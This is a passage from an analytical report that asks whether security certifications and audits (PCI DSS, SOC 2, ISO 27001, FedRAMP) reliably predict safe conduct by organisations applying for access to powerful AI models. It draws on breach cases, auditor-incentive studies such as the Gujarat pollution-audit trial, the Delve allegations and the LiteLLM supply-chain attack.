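| Coupang, 2025 | ISMS-P, obtained 2024 | A former developer's signing key still worked | Probably | Probably on paper but not working |

Narrow audit scope only partly explains these breaches. In four of the six cases, and probably in Coupang's too, at least part of what failed was something the auditors were supposed to examine. An AI company that insisted on certificates with the right scope would fix a real weakness in how it uses them, but that requirement would not have screened out Equifax or Target.

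None of the six is a clear example of a control that worked on the day of the audit and lapsed afterwards. Microsoft comes closest because it stopped replacing its consumer keys, but that lapse lasted about two years, and FedRAMP services are assessed yearly. Either the assessors also missed the lapse, or the rules didn't require anyone to check for it.

### Has a fully compliant company ever been breached?

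The council that runs PCI DSS answers cases like Heartland and Target by arguing that a fully compliant company can't be breached, so a breached company can't have been compliant (Vijayan, 2015). Visa's risk chief, Ellen Richey, brought up the Heartland breach in the opening speech at the company's March 2009 security summit and defended PCI DSS as an important tool (Dissent, 2009).

This argument is circular, because if every breach proves that the company had broken the rules, no breach can count as evidence against the rules. Companies expect to fail the assessment that follows a breach. Target told investors that it expected investigators to find it non-compliant, even though it had passed an assessment a few months before.

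In its 2015 report on payment security, Verizon found that none of the breached companies it had studied fully met PCI DSS at the time of the breach. It found the same in 2017, and a Verizon director, Rodolphe Simonetti, later told Appliance Retailer that Verizon had never investigated a card breach at a compliant organisation.

Luck is unlikely to explain this. According to CU Times' *Data Breaches Hit Half of America* (2015), only 29% of companies in the 2015 report were still fully compliant within a year of passing. If compliance made no difference to the risk, each breached company would have about a 29% chance of being compliant. The chance that ten breached companies were all non-compliant would then be 0.71¹⁰, or about 3%, and it would be smaller with more breaches. So either full compliance protects companies, or investigators judge breached companies more harshly than the rest.

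There is good reason to suspect the second, at least in part. An assessor on a routine visit has a fixed budget, checks samples, and gets much of the evidence from the company. An investigator after a breach may know how the thieves got in and can work back from there to the requirement that the company broke. A company that misses any one of the detailed requirements in PCI DSS is non-compliant. Most break-ins exploit something that the standard forbids, such as a missing update or a weak password, so the investigator will nearly always find a violation. The firm that examined Equifax's systems after its breach found shortcomings against PCI DSS.

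An equally thorough investigator might find just as much at companies that had no breach, and Verizon's own figures suggest as much. They come from *interim assessments*, checks on whether companies are still compliant between yearly validations:

| Verizon's figure | Share fully compliant |
|---|---|
| 2015 report, within a year of passing | 29% |
| 2015 interim assessments | 48.4% |
| 2016 interim assessments | 55.4% |
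| 2020 report | 27.9% |

The 2015 and 2016 interim figures are from Information Security Buzz, and the last figure is from Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure*. The swings may partly reflect changes in which companies Verizon assessed.

If 29% of ordinary companies are fully compliant, 71% are not, so it is unremarkable to find that a breached company was non-compliant. Even if every breached company is non-compliant, the likelihood ratio for non-compliance is only 1 / 0.71 ≈ 1.4, or 1 / 0.446 ≈ 2.2 with the 2016 figure. Both are weak evidence. Under the same assumption, the likelihood ratio for full compliance is zero, and an AI company could admit a fully compliant applicant with no fear of a breach. No security standard is likely to be that good, and the Microsoft case shows how a breach can exploit something that the rules don't consistently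 cover.

In Verizon's 2017 report, breached companies did worse than others on 10 of the 12 groups of requirements. Hindsight could still inflate this difference, but an investigator looking for a single broken rule is less likely to produce a difference across so many requirements. Assessors could settle whether hindsight explains it by examining breached and unbreached companies equally thoroughly, without knowing which were which. They would have to work from records made before each breach, and few companies would volunteer.

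The industry is right that companies fall out of compliance between audits. Verizon sells security consulting and benefits from saying so, but the claim is believable. Companies most often fell out of compliance in regularly testing security systems, keeping systems secure, and protecting stored data. All three require routine work that continues after the assessors leave.

This helps defend PCI DSS as a standard, but it does little to defend the certificate. An AI company reviewing an application can't know whether the applicant will be fully compliant when somebody tries to steal its login. The certificate describes a past assessment, and even in 2016, the best year in Verizon's figures, nearly half of the companies failed at least one requirement at the interim check.

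## How reliable are the audits behind the certificates?

Auditors approved Heartland's payment system a month before hackers broke into it, and Target's cash registers about two months before thieves reached them. One possible reason for such failures is that the audited company normally chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who finds too much fault may lose the customer to a more lenient competitor. The people who rely on the report, such as an AI company vetting applicants, have no say in who writes it. The best experiment on how this arrangement affects audits was done on pollution audits rather than security audits.

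### Factories that could no longer choose their auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. At the plants in the trial, a private auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the state regulator.

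Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers before the trial that the audit system produced unreliable information, even though its rules look strict. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, a team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

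The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly picked about half of them and changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, on unannounced visits that usually took place within a couple of weeks.
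4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took new measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors had not been told this would happen. The table compares the two groups, using figures calculated from the researchers' estimates for all pollutants combined.

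| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit when the colleges measured again | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old rules, the false readings clustered just below the legal limit. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors placed 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. A figure just under the limit is convenient to invent because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

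Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants randomly assigned to them. They evidently knew how to measure pollution and did it properly when they had a reason to.

Under the old rules, 44% of readings were really over the limit, and auditors passed at least 65% of those (0.288 / 0.443). Even if they also passed every reading within the limit, a clean result had a likelihood ratio of about 0.65, which is weak evidence that a plant was clean. Under the new rules, the ratio could be as low as 0.14 (0.054 / 0.385), which is close to what doctors count as strong evidence.

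Honest audits also led plants to pollute less, mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the results. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. But the share of readings within the limit had not risen significantly, because almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for being slightly over the limit, but it did so or threatened to in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit.

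The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The readings auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped. The trial also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors had it run longer.

### Does the same problem affect security audits?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, but they believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth wherever companies choose and pay their own auditors. Companies do this for SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. However, security audits differ from pollution audits in ways that probably make fabrication less common and leniency harder to detect.

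Plants in Gujarat bought audits to satisfy a regulator that, according to the researchers, hardly used them. A payroll company buys a SOC 2 report to satisfy its customers, some of whom read the list of exceptions and care which firm signed it, so auditors have a reason to protect their reputations. But a customer who asks only whether a certificate exists rewards the cheapest and quickest auditor. An AI company that accepts a link to a web page listing the certificate is closer to this kind of customer.

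Large accounting firms also have more to lose from a scandal than small pollution auditors do. Duflo and colleagues agree that a market with a few big firms gives auditors better incentives, but add that recent American history suggests this is not enough without oversight.

A security audit depends much more on judgement than a pollution reading, which has a right answer that another person can check. An accountant can help a client without writing anything false, by accepting a narrow description of the system or treating a serious failure as a minor exception. The parts of a SOC 2 examination that do have right answers would be easy to check again. A second accountant could pick 25 other former employees of Larkfield, the imaginary payroll company, and see when IT closed their accounts. Random assignment would be harder to copy because an auditor needs time to understand a company's systems,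 so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors in complex fields for more than a year at a time.

The trial shows that licensed professionals with the right skills may routinely approve clients who should fail, even when the penalties for doing so look severe. It does not show that 29% of security audits are false.

### Seals that attract the wrong applicants

A lenient certifier can do more harm than adding some errors, because it also changes who applies. Untrustworthy businesses have a lot to gain from a badge that makes them look trustworthy, so if the badge is easy to get, they may seek it more eagerly than honest businesses do. Economists call this problem *adverse selection*.

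TRUSTe sold website owners a privacy seal to show visitors. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* used safety ratings from a service called SiteAdvisor to compare sites with and without the seal among more than 500,000 popular websites. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained after allowing for each site's popularity and, roughly, its type. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* also found the difference among complex commercial sites alone, so it isn't only because shops have both more seals and more problems than simple information pages.

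If only a small share of the sites had the seal, these rates give it a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 for being untrustworthy, compared with 2 for lacking a certificate in the invented example of 1,000 applicants. A visitor would have done slightly better to treat the seal as a warning.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or pages first. Both claims may be true without affecting the comparison, because certification can improve every site that goes through it and still attract sites that were much worse to begin with. A better defence is that TRUSTe's standards concerned privacy choices, while SiteAdvisor rated safety more broadly. But visitors who saw a seal marked "TRUSTe" could easily have assumed it covered more than privacy.

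Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His study also covers websites in the 2000s, and by his account TRUSTe did little to verify whether applicants deserved trust. ISO/IEC 27001 auditors check far more, so there is no reason to expect certificate holders to be worse than average. The study is still useful because it shows that a small number of careless applicants can make a certificate unreliable.

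Go back to the invented example, in which 790 of 1,000 applicants hold a certificate and 210 don't. Of the 210, 20 would suffer a diversion. Suppose that a new audit firm starts selling easy certificates. Ten of those 20 organisations buy one, as do 19 of the other 190. Only 29 of the 819 certificates are now worthless, under 4%, yet:

| | Diversion within a year | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
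| Certified | 40 | 819 | 4.9% |
| Not certified | 10 | 181 | 5.5% |

The risks used to be 3.8% and 9.5%. The certificate has lost nearly all its predictive value, although more than 96% of the audits are as good as before. Organisations heading for trouble are rare, so moving a few of them from one row to the other makes a large difference. These figures depend on the assumption that careless organisations are five times as likely as careful ones to buy an easy certificate, which may be too pessimistic. If both kinds were equally likely to buy one, the certificate would keep most of its predictive value.

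### Scanners that passed flawed shops

Automated tests can also be too lenient. Under PCI DSS, many merchants must have an approved company scan their websites for weaknesses every three months. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) built an online shop with deliberate security flaws and had six approved scanning services examine it. None of the six fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and the researchers found that scanners were certifying merchants that still had major vulnerabilities.

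The researchers then wrote a simple scanner, which was more precise than w3af, an established free tool, and ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites. They found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. Passing a scan was therefore weak evidence that a shop met the standard. This doesn't mean that 86% of the shops were about to be hacked, since a site can have a violation for years without anyone stealing a card number.

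These findings don't show whether the scanners were deliberately lenient or just poor. Scanning companies had a reason to be lenient, because merchants choose and pay them, and a company that failed 86% of its customers would lose most of them. An AI company reading the certificate would be equally misled in either case. The test by Rahaman and colleagues was similar to the re-measurement in Gujarat. They knew the right answer because they had planted the flaws themselves, and they could have repeated the test every year at little cost. They also sent their results to the council that runs PCI DSS, to help it improve enforcement.

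### Faults in the standards themselves

Even an honest and skilled auditor can only check a company against what the standard requires. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Halliday and colleagues (2020) examined what could still go wrong at an organisation that complied perfectly. Six researchers read three American security standards line by line, noting where a requirement was missing, unclear or likely to cause problems itself, and then asked experts to evaluate their findings.

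Gaps in the security standards have nothing to do with who pays the auditor, so changing auditors' incentives would not fix them. Microsoft's 2023 breach partly reflected such a gap. But reviewing the standards on paper can't show how often gaps lead to breaches, and a company may follow another standard that covers the gap.

Many organisations know about the gaps. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu et al., 2022) found that providers of essential services, such as electricity and healthcare, add their own security measures to make up for what compulsory programmes leave out. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore differ greatly in security measures that no auditor has to check. An AI company could learn about these measures by asking applicants what they do beyond the standard, and why.

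### The Delve allegations

Delve is an American start-up that sells software for getting through compliance audits quickly. Such software typically connects to a company's systems, collects evidence such as login settings and staff records, and prepares it for an outside auditor. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It reached a valuation of $300 million with backing from the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

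In March 2026 a former Delve client using the pseudonym DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026), which accuses the company of fraud and alleges that it falsely convinced hundreds of customers that they were compliant. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver accuses Delve of inventing evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the results. The Tech adds that DeepDelver described Delve's "US-based auditors" as fronts for foreign certification mills.

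Delve denies this. It attributed the similarity between its customers' reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the articles a "coordinated smear campaign", and Kaushik said the articles mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Kocalar called this "parting ways", but Hills reported in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, had confirmed that the accelerator asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Several customers, including the software company Lovable, announced they were moving to competitors.

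None of this proves the allegations. The Tech's article of 9 April mentions no finding by a court, a regulator or a professional body. Y Combinator is an investor, and its trust in a company can break down for many reasons. Customers may have left because their own clients would no longer accept a report connected with Delve, whatever its quality. Similar wording across reports is weak evidence, because many honest auditors use templates. Identical test results at companies with different systems would be much stronger evidence. An investigator could settle the matter by comparing the auditors' working papers with what the customers' systems looked like at the time.

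An AI company could not have told from applicants' documents whether the audits were reliable. If the allegations are true, a customer would have had a complete report, with dates, a list of tests and an auditor's signature, and it would have passed Anthropic's published checks. The customer might not have known anything was wrong either. IANS notes that companies that relied on flawed certificates may still be liable for the consequences.

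Whatever the truth about Delve, a company that sells this kind of software also has an interest in the customer passing. If it recommends the auditor too, the auditor may depend on it for steady work and could lose many clients, rather than one, over a single strict report. Delve advertised itself as the fastest platform. Good automation can speed up an audit, since collecting evidence by hand is slow, but an unusually quick audit deserves the same suspicion as the 24,000-rupee audits in Gujarat.

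### How FedRAMP approved a service its reviewers doubted

FedRAMP has a stronger design than SOC 2. The cloud company still hires and pays an assessor, but government staff then review the results. In March 2026 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported how this worked for GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data. (The Chinese hackers of 2023 had broken into the less expensive version, GCC.)

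The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an assessor hired by Microsoft had examined it and the department had done its own evaluation. FedRAMP's staff then began the final review. They asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers, starting with the email system, Exchange Online. Over three years they held 18 technical sessions and spent 480 hours on the review without getting the detail they wanted. John Bergin, Microsoft's representative in the talks, told ProPublica that something was always missing because FedRAMP had no standard for such diagrams.

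Microsoft paid two firms, first Coalfire and then Kratos, to assess GCC High. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both admitted privately that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they would not put in an official report, which implies that its own staff expected paid assessors to hold back. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully examine. The agency that runs FedRAMP says this payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who behave professionally.

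FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 and told Microsoft to start again. Microsoft and the Justice Department, which was already using the service, objected. In 2024, a new FedRAMP team finished reviewing only two of the many services in GCC High, found problems with how quickly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing the system's overall security. FedRAMP still approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, largely because so many agencies already depended on it, and attached a cover report describing the deficiencies and unknown risks. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions of the approval.

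The reviewers here seem to have done what independent reviewers should do. Some of the pressure to approve came from a customer, the party an audit is supposed to protect. AI companies have a milder version of this conflict, because the applicants they admit pay for access. The final decision also left out most of the information. FedRAMP's doubts were in a report written for government agencies, so an outsider who knew only that GCC High was approved would not know about them. ProPublica's investigation covers one approval and does not show that the missing diagrams hid a dangerous flaw, but it describes how a large supplier can outlast its reviewers.

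FedRAMP may now be less able to resist pressure. ProPublica reports that it has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while it is approving record numbers of products.

Companies can also mislead an assessor who is trying to do a good job. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture. Prosecutors allege that the employee hid deficiencies in a cloud platform from Accenture's assessors and told colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. The former employee has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it alerted the government to the matter.

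### Who checks the auditors?

American accounting firms that carry out SOC 2 examinations must go through *peer review*, normally every three years. Another accounting firm reads the files from a sample of their engagements, which should include SOC examinations, and gives a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail. Customers can ask to see the result.

For ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent is *accreditation*, in which national bodies such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States check whether a certification body follows the international rules for audits. Their assessors visit its offices, read its files and watch some of its auditors at work. Accreditation is voluntary, and a certification body without it can still issue ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. An AI company that accepts any valid certificate without asking whether the certifier is accredited treats the two kinds as equal.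 Inc. reports that DeepDelver accused Delve of using unaccredited overseas firms. If so, checking accreditation would have exposed the problem with the ISO certificates.

Both safeguards should catch incompetent auditors and sloppy records, but they are less suited to catching a lenient auditor with tidy files. A peer reviewer reads the evidence that the auditor collected but doesn't go back to the client to check whether it was genuine. An auditor will presumably take more care on a day when an accreditation assessor is watching. The accounting firm under review also usually chooses and pays its peer reviewer, so the reviewer has the same kind of conflict of interest as the auditor.

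None of the studies here measures whether peer review or accreditation makes security audits more accurate. Gujarat is a discouraging comparison, because regular recertification there did not stop auditors from filing false readings. FedRAMP, which approves its own assessors, did put one of them, Kratos, on a corrective action plan that could have ended in the loss of its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors extra training. ProPublica does not report whether Kratos's later assessments improved.

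In the Gujarat reform, an independent person measured the same thing again without warning, a check that these safeguards lack. Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs that, near the end of the trial, re-measuring one of an audit firm's plants led the firm to report more accurately at its other plants under the old rules. The firm had apparently realised that those plants might be next. They put the cost of the whole reform at roughly $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cutting pollution, against benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

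## Is certification mostly for show?

Even an honest, well-paid security auditor can approve a company whose staff ignore the approved rules for most of the year, because auditors mainly see documents and samples. Critics call it compliance theatre when a company meets the form of a standard without becoming more secure. Part of their argument has support, especially the claim that customers accept certificates without investigating further. But none of the studies below shows that most certified companies comply only in form.

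### Why companies keep their rules and their work apart

The classic sociological explanation is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because society regards them as proper. An organisation with the expected structure can more easily attract money and support and defend itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not the structure improves its work.

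General rules often fit particular cases badly. An organisation loses time if it enforces such a rule strictly, but may lose its good standing if it drops the rule. Meyer and Rowan argued that it can avoid both losses by keeping the rule, letting staff work around it, and not inspecting too closely, since a close inspection would only document the gap between the rule and what staff do. They called this *decoupling*. Outsiders help by overlooking the discrepancies.

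Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary payroll company, adopts a rule that a manager must approve every AI test in writing. The engineers often want to start a test minutes after finding a problem, when the manager is in a meeting. So the manager begins signing a stack of approvals each Monday for whatever the engineers may want to test that week. An accountant who samples 20 tests will find 20 signatures, all dated before the test, even though the manager didn't decide whether any of those tests should run.

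Decoupling should be most common where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which buyers can inspect, with schools, which people judge largely by credentials. Security is closer to schools, because a year without a breach may reflect good safeguards or good luck. But their argument is theoretical, and they thought decoupled organisations could still be well run, since staff can do good work by informal means. If this is true of security, certificates held for show are about as common among safe applicants as unsafe ones, so an AI company should ignore such a certificate rather than count it against the applicant.

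The accounting scholar Michael Power made a similar criticism of audits in *The Audit Society* (1999), arguing that political demands for accountability have pushed organisations to present their performance in a form auditors can check, often with damaging side effects. His later work on risk management found that easily auditable risks got more attention than complex ones, according to a summary for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. At Larkfield, an auditor could check in an hour whether all twelve engineers use two-step login. Finding out whether one of them is using the model against a stranger's network would take far longer, so a company preparing for an audit will probably work on the logins.

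The security technologist Bruce Schneier coined the phrase "security theatre", according to the American public radio network PRI (2008). Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, defines it as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. One of his examples is the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the 2001 attacks. Schneier also objects that theatre uses up resources. If a firm's only security specialist spends a month collecting screenshots for an auditor, they can't spend that month installing updates. Fadilpašić's *87% of cybersecurity managers say quick compliance programs are actually increasing risk* (2026) suggests that many security managers share this worry, though opinions are much weaker evidence than a count of incidents.

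Schneier (2007) also partly defends security theatre. *In Praise of Security Theater* describes a hospital that put electronic tags on newborn babies to prevent abductions, which happen to about 1 American baby in 375,000. The tags mainly reassure parents, and they protect the hospital if a family sues. Schneier thinks such reassurance is useful when people are more afraid than they need to be. This defence may not apply to AI companies, because there is no public figure for how often approved organisations go wrong. The legal benefit applies more directly, since an AI company could show a court after an incident that it had asked for a certificate. That gives it a reason to ask for one even if certificates predict nothing.

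### What happens when a certificate unlocks a model

Measures tend to become less accurate once people are rewarded for scoring well on them, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. Certificates can lose value this way when careless companies buy easy ones, but they can also lose value when every auditor is strict.

A company that seeks certification only to get access to a model has a reason to submit its smallest and tidiest system, because the audit will be cheaper and turn up fewer problems. It would still get a valid certificate, just like a company that submitted its riskiest systems because it wanted to improve.

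The reward for getting certified is currently weak, because Anthropic accepts other proofs and most holders probably got their certificates to satisfy other customers. Those customers also rewarded certification, so certificates may already be somewhat less useful as evidence. Requiring a certificate would create a much stronger reward, so an AI company that did this could give more weight to certificates held since before the rule than to those obtained a month before applying.

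### Hospitals that bought security products

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, looked for decoupling in American hospitals. They combined records on more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 with records of 938 data breaches, and counted how many of ten security products, including firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers, each hospital used.

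The researchers couldn't observe whether a hospital had built these products into its daily work or bought them for appearance, so they used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over the years. They then checked whether the groups matched the predictions of theories like Meyer and Rowan's, and called the groups "symbolic" and "substantive" adopters.

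Risk rose steeply in the symbolic group and stayed roughly flat in the substantive group after 2006. By 2013 the model's estimate of the yearly chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher for symbolic adopters. Hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group if they were small, old, run for profit, religious, slow to adopt new technology or part of a small chain. Teaching hospitals were less likely to be in it, which the researchers had not expected.

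This supports the critics less than it seems to. The model grouped hospitals by their breach trends, so one group was bound to look worse. The link with hospital size is a fairer test, but a small hospital may have more breaches because it can't afford specialists. The researchers also counted a breach at a hospital chain as a breach at every hospital in the chain. More than a fifth of the breaches were in 2006, and one incident at a large chain could shape a whole group's trend.

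The symbolic group must also have been small. Only 121 of 5,882 hospitals, about 2%, had a breach in 2013. If symbolic adopters each had at least a 38% chance of a breach, they can't have made up much more than 5% of hospitals (0.021 / 0.378). So even if the labels are right, they aren't evidence that most hospitals adopted security for show.

Sincere adoption did not clearly help either. Among the substantive hospitals, each extra product went with about 46% higher odds of a breach in 2005, and this relationship did not improve significantly later. Angst and colleagues suggest that hospitals known for advanced security may attract hackers. None of these figures apply directly to AI companies' certificates, because the study counted products.

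### Would employees share a password?

A certified company depends on employees who follow the rules when nobody is checking. Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev, in *The Role of Employees' Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance*, studied such compliance in an experiment with 437 full-time employees in the United States. Each participant imagined working for ApricotCloud, an invented cloud company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The researchers randomly varied two messages. One described breaking the certificate's rules as either likely or unlikely to cause a serious security breach, and the other described it as either likely or unlikely to lose the company customers.

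Participants then read about a colleague, Jamie, who shares a password with a coworker, which saves the company time and money but breaks the rules. The researchers asked them whether they would follow the rules in that situation, how afraid they would be if they didn't, and how burdensome the rules were. Sharing a login is also one of the simplest forms of diversion.

The burden of following the rules had the largest effect on people's willingness to comply, lowering it by 0.32 in the researchers' model, where effects run on a scale from about −1 to 1. Fear raised willingness by 0.27, and the prospect of a security breach affected willingness only by increasing fear. When participants explained their fear, they often mentioned losing their job, and only a fifth named consequences for the company.

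The threat of losing customers lowered willingness to comply by 0.14. This finding best supports the critics, because "we need the certificate to keep our customers" is close to "we need the certificate to get the model". Danylak and colleagues cite earlier research in which customer pressure also made companies take a certificate less seriously. But they urge caution until someone replicates the result, with good reason. The simple correlation between fear of losing customers and willingness to comply was almost zero (0.01), and the negative effect appears only after controlling for other factors. The study also measured what people said they would do in an invented situation, which may differ from what they do at work.

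The finding about burden is easier to believe and fits Meyer and Rowan's account of why staff work around rules. It also suggests that decoupling is partly a design problem. If a new colleague has to wait two weeks for a login, people will share passwords, whatever the company's certificate requires.

### What customers accept as proof

Meyer and Rowan expected outsiders to help keep up appearances, and a study from Denmark found direct evidence of this. For *No Silver Bullet*, Asadi, Biering and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people at 15 software companies, most with fewer than 50 employees, about how they prove to customers that their products are secure.

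Some customers require a certificate before they will buy. One customer liked a company's product a lot, but its data protection officer would not allow the purchase without a SOC 2 report or something similar. Other customers accept documents showing that a supplier follows ISO/IEC 27001 without being certified. One interviewee's company chose this option because certification was too expensive, and because losing a certificate later would look worse than never having had one.

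Few customers seem to study what they receive. An interviewee whose company uses the accounting firm PwC described customers' attitude as "If PwC says it's OK, it's OK." When another company asked customers to explain some of the questions on their security forms, the customers admitted several times that they didn't know what they were asking.

These are suppliers' accounts of their customers, and the researchers did not interview the customers or examine anyone's security. But a supplier has little reason to falsely claim that customers don't read its audit report.

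### What certificates are good for

Defenders can accept much of this and still argue that certification is worth having. They make four main claims, some better supported by evidence than others.

The first is that certificates set a minimum standard. The evidence for this is reasonable for Cyber Essentials, whose holders make fewer insurance claims. It is poor for ISO/IEC 27001, since many holders in the British evaluation lacked some of the basic controls that Cyber Essentials covers. A certificate does screen out companies with no security programme at all if the audit was genuine, which the allegations against Delve put in doubt.

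Certification may also help security teams get funding. A manager who can't prove that a new logging system will prevent a breach can still warn the finance director that the company will fail its audit without it. Meyer and Rowan thought that a department gains power by doing well on such formal measures, so even a certificate that the directors want only for show could lead to money for real improvements. One Danish interviewee's company had invested heavily from the start in being able to demonstrate its security, because its customers all asked for the same things. None of the studies here measures whether certification leads companies to spend more on protection or only on demonstrating it.

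There is better evidence that certificates make suppliers easier to compare. Large customers in Denmark each send suppliers a slightly different questionnaire of 75 to 300 questions, and the suppliers would rather show every customer the same certificate. An AI company that sent 300 questions to 1,000 applicants would have 300,000 answers to read. But the interviews show only that certificates save effort. They don't show whether buyers who rely on certificates choose safer suppliers, which is the same unanswered question as whether certificates predict safe use.

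Certification forces companies to keep basic records almost by definition, because auditors work largely from records. Some of the Danish companies said that following a standard gave their security work a structure, even without a certificate. Records also help after an incident, when investigators need to know who had access on a particular day. They could help an AI company investigate a diversion at Larkfield if they covered the right workspace.

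### Who is shut out

The Danish companies gave price, paperwork and regular audits among their main reasons for not getting certified. A firm of eight people has to write most of the same documents as a firm of 800, and it has fewer customers to spread the cost over. One company told a small customer that it would produce a certificate only if the customer paid for it.

Anthropic's rules soften this by accepting other evidence, but the alternatives favour large companies. A listed company usually publishes an annual report with a cybersecurity section, so its in-house team can meet the requirement at no extra cost. A private software firm with 30 employees has no such report and would have to buy an audit or run a paid bug bounty for a year before applying. One of the Danish companies has 10 to 49 employees and supplies software to airports worldwide. If firms like that can't use the strongest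 models to test their own code, attackers with similar models may find the flaws first.

A strict certification requirement could also turn away the wrong applicants. In the earlier invented example, the large certified organisations suffered diversions more often than the small uncertified ones, so an AI company that required certificates would admit the riskier group and refuse the safer one. If the small organisations then bought certificates only to qualify, those certificates might be the least meaningful. In the American study, small hospitals were more likely to be symbolic adopters, possibly because organisations with little money adopt the form of a practice to avoid its full cost.

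An audit would show very little about an independent researcher who works alone, because there are no departing employees to sample and no colleagues whose access needs reviewing. Anthropic and OpenAI already reserve their higher tiers for organisations, so certification isn't what currently keeps these researchers out.

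## What has gone wrong when approved organisations used powerful AI models?

None of the six breaches at certified companies involved an AI model. Several incidents in 2026 did, but in most of them outsiders can't tell whether the organisation at fault held a certificate. Only two organisations are known to have held one, and neither certificate gave much warning of the failure. One was based on audits of disputed quality, and the other probably didn't cover the systems that failed.

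### From a poisoned software library to Claude Mythos

LiteLLM is a free software library that connects applications to AI models from many companies. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two versions containing malicious code, according to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026). They used publishing credentials stolen through Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws.

The code collected login details and keys from machines that installed it, then used them to get into more accounts and software. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the AI company FutureSearch, found the malware because a bug in it crashed his computer. The malicious versions were removed within hours, but developers download LiteLLM up to 3.4 million times a day. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and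 434,000 pipelines, the automated systems that build and test software.

The day after the attack, LiteLLM's website still displayed SOC 2 and ISO 27001 badges, TechCrunch reported in *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026). LiteLLM had obtained both through Delve, the start-up accused of inventing audit evidence. Delve denies the accusation. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM's enterprise page claimed a SOC 2 Type II report, and another page offered the reports on request. An AI company following Anthropic's published rules for Red Team Access could have accepted those reports.

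Even a thorough audit might not have prevented the attack. TechCrunch points out that SOC 2 is supposed to cover a company's policies on outside software, but that malware can still get through. The case therefore can't establish whether these audits were poor. LiteLLM has since begun recertifying through Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and its *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces the first result.

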